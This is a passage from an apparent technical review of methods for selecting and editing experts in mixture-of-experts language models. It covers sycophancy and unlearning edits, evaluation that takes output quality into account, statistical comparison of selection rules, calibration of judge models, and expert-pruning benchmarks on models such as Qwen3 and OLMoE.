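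The routing baseline, which shifts weight away from experts associated with the opinion, removed between 23 and 41 per cent of the push and lowered GSM8K accuracy to between 68 and 85 per cent of the original. This fits the view that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts the router selects. But the baseline differs from the other methods in both which components it edits and how it edits them, so the comparison doesn't test the choice of components on its own.

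The most informative comparison for the selection is between training the gates from the selected components and training them from all components. With the best type of gate, starting from all components removed an average of 65.5 per cent of the belief push in the initial trials, against 59.4 per cent when starting from the selected ones, and it also did better on GSM8K. The researchers used the wider start for the final tests. The trained gates relied mainly on a few middle and later components, which supports the localisation as a description of where sycophancy arises, but training found those components without the search.

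All these edits act on the one token where the model chooses an option, so they can't show how steering would affect a written answer, which needs a different kind of grading.

### Comparing places to edit

To find out whether a selection rule helps, a researcher has to apply the same edit to different components and compare the results when the edits have worked equally well. Suppose retraining one set of experts lowers accuracy on the forget questions to 27 per cent and MMLU accuracy to 55, while retraining another set gives 40 and 58. The second set might be the better choice, or its MMLU accuracy might be higher only because the model has forgotten less. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by training with every method until accuracy on the forget questions reached about the same level, then comparing what the model retained.

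For experts, the alternatives should include random and matched control sets like those in the previous section. Each set requires its own training run, so this is practical for perhaps a dozen candidates but not for thousands. Ablation, gradients and routing counts can supply the candidates, and the researcher can choose among these candidates by how well the edited models perform on held-out data.

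## Judging the result by the quality of what the model writes

A behaviour can disappear because an edit has damaged the model's writing in general. Suppose a researcher edits 20 experts to stop a model from apologising, and then finds no apologies in its next 200 answers. The edit may have worked as intended, but the answers would also contain no apologies if the model now wrote "the the the" in reply to everything. An edit can also push the model off topic, so that it answers a complaint about a late parcel with a polite paragraph on the history of the postal service.

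Accuracy tests have the same weakness. In Xie and colleagues' unlearning tests on Qwen1.5-MoE, the method that looked most successful by accuracy on hazardous topics also reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to chance level.

### Three nested rates

A quality-aware evaluation counts an output as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is also worth reading. It helps to report three rates, all as shares of the same set of outputs:

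1. **Changed:** the output shows the new behaviour, or no longer shows the old one.
2. **Changed and readable:** it is also made up of proper sentences, without garbling or endless repetition.
3. **Changed, readable and useful:** it also addresses the request and gives a specific answer.

Each rate includes the conditions of the previous one, so the rates cannot rise from one level to the next. A simple program can detect empty or repetitive text, but a person or language model must judge usefulness, for example by grading each output from 1 to 5 and counting a 4 or 5 as useful.

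Suppose the aim is to make a model answer in a formal register. A researcher selects experts by rule X, edits them and collects 200 answers, then does the same with rule Y, using the same kind of edit:

| | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Formal and readable | 120 (60%) | 110 (55%) |
| Formal, readable and useful | 60 (30%) | 95 (47.5%) |

Rule X looks better if the researcher only checks for formality. But 40 of its 160 formal answers are strings of words like "hereby" and "pursuant", and another 60 are well written but vague or off topic. Rule Y produces formal answers less often, but 79 per cent of them are useful, compared with 38 per cent for X. Y is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to use the edited model.

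The unedited model's answers should be graded the same way. If the judge finds only 170 of its 200 answers useful, no edit is likely to reach 200, and Y's 95 should be compared with 170. If the aim is to remove a behaviour, the prompts should be ones where the unedited model shows it. Otherwise, some of the successes would have happened without the edit.

All three rates describe only the prompts used to test the behaviour. A separate test has to check abilities that the edit should not change, such as arithmetic, programming and answering factual questions. It should include tasks on which the original model does well. If the original model solves only 3 per cent of a set of programming problems, its score can barely fall, so a low score after the edit reveals little about the damage.

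### How large a difference has to be

Another 200 prompts would give somewhat different counts. If two rules have success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n separate outputs, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With both rates near 60 per cent and 200 outputs per rule, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A gap of three points is 0.6 standard errors. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +13 points, so either rule could be the better one. An observed gap of three points would need about 2,050 outputs per rule to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

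In the formal-register example, X leads by 20 points (4.5 standard errors) at the first level, and Y leads by 17.5 points (3.7 standard errors) at the third. The reversal is therefore real, but X's five-point lead at the middle level could easily be due to chance.

Using the same prompts for both rules usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the prompts on which the rules disagree affect the gap. Suppose one rule succeeds where the other fails on 16 prompts, and the opposite happens on 10. The gap is again three points, but the standard error falls to 2.5, which is still too large to show that one rule is better. If the rules disagreed on only six prompts, all in favour of the same rule, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2/64, or about 3 per cent, if the rules were equally good.

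This calculation covers only the choice of prompts. The same rule might select different experts from a different sample of discovery data, and retraining those experts with a different random seed might give a different model. To draw conclusions about the rule itself, a researcher also has to repeat the selection and the edit.

### A single score for steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combine similar requirements into one number. Their benchmark tests methods for steering a model towards a concept. If the concept is baseball and the instruction is "Write a poem", the model should write a good poem with baseball in it. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

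score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as 0 if any of the grades is 0. Stronger steering tends to bring in more of the concept at the cost of the other two, as in this invented example:

| Steering strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
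| Extreme | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Strong steering scores no better than no steering on the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is zero for both a fluent answer that lacks the concept and garbled text about baseball.

The harmonic mean of the grades has to be taken for each answer before averaging over answers. Suppose half the answers mention baseball often but are unreadable, with grades of 2, 2 and 0, while the other half are fluent but never mention it, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. The average grades are 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though the harmonic mean for every answer is 0.

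The combined score doesn't show how a model failed. An average of 1.2 can come from a model that includes the concept but writes poorly, or from one that writes well but expresses the concept only weakly. The separate grades are still needed to decide what to fix.

The result also depends on the steering strength. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a model bring up the Eiffel Tower, found that the range of usable strengths was narrow and that no single value worked well across prompts. Steering several related features at once worked only slightly better than steering one well-chosen feature.

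When many steering strengths or components are compared, the best one's score is partly due to luck. AxBench therefore chooses the strength using half of the instructions and tests it on the other half.

In the original AxBench comparison, features from sparse autoencoders steered worse than several simple methods, and prompting did best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that part of the problem was the choice of features. They looked for features that were active on many of the tokens in forum posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", but seldom active on other posts, and kept those that also had a measurable influence on the model's output. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets the strength on some instructions and scores it on the rest.

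Steering Gemma 2 with features selected this way nearly matched the benchmark's reference results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The low scores in the original comparison were therefore partly due to poor selection. Usage on labelled text was a helpful guide for selecting features, at least when combined with a check on the output. Steering still did worse than prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts.

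Jørgensen and Hansen used only the concept grade to check whether a feature's label was correct. The combined score also depends on how well the model follows instructions in general, which has little to do with whether a feature represents baseball.

### Checking the judge against people

Language models can grade thousands of outputs quickly, but their grades may differ from those people would give. To check a judge, researchers have several people label a sample of outputs without knowing which method produced them, take the majority label for each, and compare it with the judge's. For 150 outputs the result might be:

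| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 50 | 15 |
| Judge: failure | 10 | 75 |

The judge agrees with the majority on 125 outputs, or 83 per cent. But a judge that rejected everything would agree on 60 per cent, simply because most of the outputs are failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Given how often the judge and the people each call an output a success, they would agree on 51 per cent of outputs if their labels were unrelated, so

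kappa = (0.833 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.66,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is also worth measuring how often the people agree with one another, since a judge can hardly be expected to match a majority more closely than the individual people do.

Whether the judge's errors matter depends on how they are distributed between the rules. Suppose that, for both rules, the judge accepts 90 per cent of the useful answers and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the others. Rule X's true rate of 30 per cent would then appear as 0.9 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 41 per cent and Y's true rate of 47.5 per cent as 53 per cent, so the gap would shrink but Y would still rank higher.

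Now suppose the judge favours long, formal-sounding answers and wrongly accepts 40 per cent of X's failures. Rule X's measured rate rises to 55 per cent, which puts it ahead of Y. The judge's overall agreement with people could still be fairly high. The human sample should therefore include enough outputs from each rule to estimate the judge's errors separately, with many borderline cases such as fluent answers that miss the point.

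### Pruned models and the choice of test

Pruning provides the largest harmless comparison of rules for selecting experts. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the choice of benchmark strongly affected which score seemed best. They scored the experts on half a million tokens of general web text and removed a quarter of them from every layer. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B were as follows (higher is better):

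| Score used for pruning | Multiple choice | Programming, EvalPlus | Creative writing, WildBench | School maths, GSM8K | Harder maths, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 0.737 | 0.871 | 0.644 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| Routing frequency | 0.732 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.904 | 0.196 |
| Gate mass | 0.734 | 0.003 | 0.612 | 0.913 | 0.202 |
| EAN | 0.735 | 0.001 | 0.623 | 0.910 | 0.194 |
| REAP | 0.721 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.879 | 0.778 |
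| MAN | 0.727 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.937 | 0.792 |

Pruning with EAN lowered the model's multiple-choice performance by only 0.002, the smallest drop for any pruning score, but left the model hardly able to write a working program. Pruning with MAN preserved nearly all of the model's programming ability.

Software scores multiple-choice tests of this kind by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A program takes many tokens to write, and a single mistake can break it. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, a 200-token program has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one. At 1 per cent per token, that chance falls to 13 per cent.

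But length can't be the whole explanation, because routing frequency did best on creative writing and MAN did worst. (The writing test has only 146 prompts, so the smaller gaps there are uncertain.) A more likely reason is that general web text contains little code. Frequency, gate mass and EAN are sums over the whole dataset, so they give low scores to experts that mostly process code. REAP and MAN are averages over each expert's own tokens, so they can still score those experts highly.

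Results with other scoring data support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues scored the experts on programming examples, the model pruned by routing frequency reached 0.862 on EvalPlus, almost as much as the original. In OLMoE, routing frequency then did better than MAN, by 0.341 to 0.243. But when half of Qwen3's experts were removed on the basis of programming data, the model pruned with MAN fell to 0.275 on creative writing, although it still reached 0.850 on EvalPlus. An evaluation limited to programming would have missed this drop.

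### Perplexity, multiple choice and written answers

Perplexity is another common measure of a pruned model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Computing it requires only a forward pass over existing text.

Li and Xu (2027), in *FN-Prune*, report perplexity on Wikipedia text alongside multiple-choice accuracy and written solutions to mathematics problems. Their own method removes the experts whose absence would least change the running total after its next normalisation step. They compare it with ten published methods, some of which merge experts or replace them with constants instead of deleting them. The table gives a selection of the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with the number of experts halved. WinoGrande, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice test, and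 all columns except perplexity are in per cent:

| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | MMLU | WinoGrande | GSM8K, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 9.14 | 77.9 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| FN-Prune | 10.15 | 61.4 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| MC-SMoE (merging) | 10.35 | 46.2 | 69.3 | 55.6 |
| MoE Pathfinder | 10.50 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| OWL-to-MoE | 10.60 | 56.0 | 68.9 | 26.2 |
| NAEE | 12.81 | 47.1 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
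| HC-SMoE (merging) | 32.78 | 41.2 | 56.4 | 59.6 |

Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between low perplexity and success on the GSM8K mathematics problems is only about 0.45. FN-Prune and OWL-to-MoE have almost the same perplexity, but their scores differ by 43 points. HC-SMoE has three times the perplexity of OWL-to-MoE, yet it solves more than twice as many problems. The worst failure does show up in perplexity, since the method with the highest value, 149.52, solved no problems.

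A pruned model can have a lower perplexity than the original but do worse on other tests. When the pruning method EEP-Prune removed a quarter of OLMoE's experts, perplexity fell from 15.41 to 13.42, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.4 to 35.4 per cent. The method searches for a good set of experts, and this search may have adapted the model to text like that in the perplexity test.

FN-Prune beats the next-best method on GSM8K by 7.5 points, about four standard errors on 1,319 problems, so its lead isn't just luck with the questions. Luck in the selection is harder to rule out, because Li and Xu used one text collection for scoring and one random seed. The grading also gives no credit for a correct number in the wrong format.

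To test the ranking on its own, Li and Xu also deleted the least frequently selected experts, with the same number from each layer. When half the experts were removed, FN-Prune's ranking gave a lower perplexity than this control in all three models, with the largest difference in OLMoE (32.48 against 49.14). When a quarter were removed, it did so in only one. Perplexity is only loosely related to the quality of written answers, so this control is weak evidence that the ranking also preserves the ability to write solutions.

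Results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. With half of its experts removed using REAP, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 84.9 per cent of GSM8K problems in Liu and colleagues' tests and 21.9 per cent in Li and Xu's. The two teams used different versions of the model, different text for scoring and different prompts. A ranking of methods from one study may therefore not hold in another.

### What pruning results can't tell us

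Pruning tests which experts the model can do without, which is different from finding the experts that cause a behaviour. Removing a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts means deleting 1,536 of them at once. If the model can no longer program, a handful of those experts may have been essential, or each may have contributed a little. A score can also be excellent for pruning because it keeps the experts that every task needs, even if it can't distinguish the experts behind one behaviour from the rest.

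The result of pruning also depends on how the remaining experts work together. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that two high-scoring experts may duplicate each other, while a lower-scoring one supplies something no other expert can. They therefore look for the set of experts that together best reproduce the layer's original output. Trying every set is possible in Mixtral, where there are 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, but not in a model that keeps 64 of 128, where there are about 2 × 10³⁷. Their method instead gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, optimizes all the weights together by gradient descent, and keeps the experts with the largest weights.

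They show that ranking experts by a fixed score can be understood as a first-order approximation to this search. The score is the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to an expert's weight at one starting point. The slopes change as the search proceeds, so an expert becomes less valuable once another performs its function.

After pruning experts and retraining those that remained, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues improved on the best competing method by up to 15 percentage points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B kept 97 per cent of its score on one mathematics benchmark after losing three quarters of its experts. The researchers judged the models by the solutions and programs the models wrote, which is a demanding test. But they pruned separate models for mathematics and programming, each with data from its own field, so these results don't show how much of the models'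 other abilities survived.

### Two direct comparisons that disagree

Two studies of safety behaviour compare selection rules more directly. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules on one model and found that routing statistics did better than gradients and ablation under both loose and strict scoring. Subtracting scores on normal data added about three points under the strictest scoring, but a gap that small is not reliable on a few hundred outputs. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) used a different intervention and found that gradients did better than routing frequency in nearly all conditions.

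The difference in intervention alone could reverse the order. The best component for one kind of edit may be a poor choice for another, as the previous section's argument about usage and retraining suggests. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the intervention, someone would have to test every rule with every intervention on the same models. A harmless behaviour, such as the formal register, would be suitable for this test.

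The two studies also computed their gradients from different losses. The May study used a loss on the behaviour itself. Siddiky and colleagues used the model's loss in predicting the prompt text, and ignored the sign of the gradient. Their score shows which components the model's predictions are sensitive to, but not which behaviour would change or in which direction. The failure of one score is therefore little evidence against the other.

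The choice of model may also matter. The May comparison of rules used one model, while Siddiky and colleagues used five, with between 256 and 6,144 routed experts. The gradient's advantage varied considerably among those five. Models differ in how evenly their routers spread tokens and how much their experts duplicate one another. Both differences could affect how well a usage count or a gradient predicts the result of an edit.
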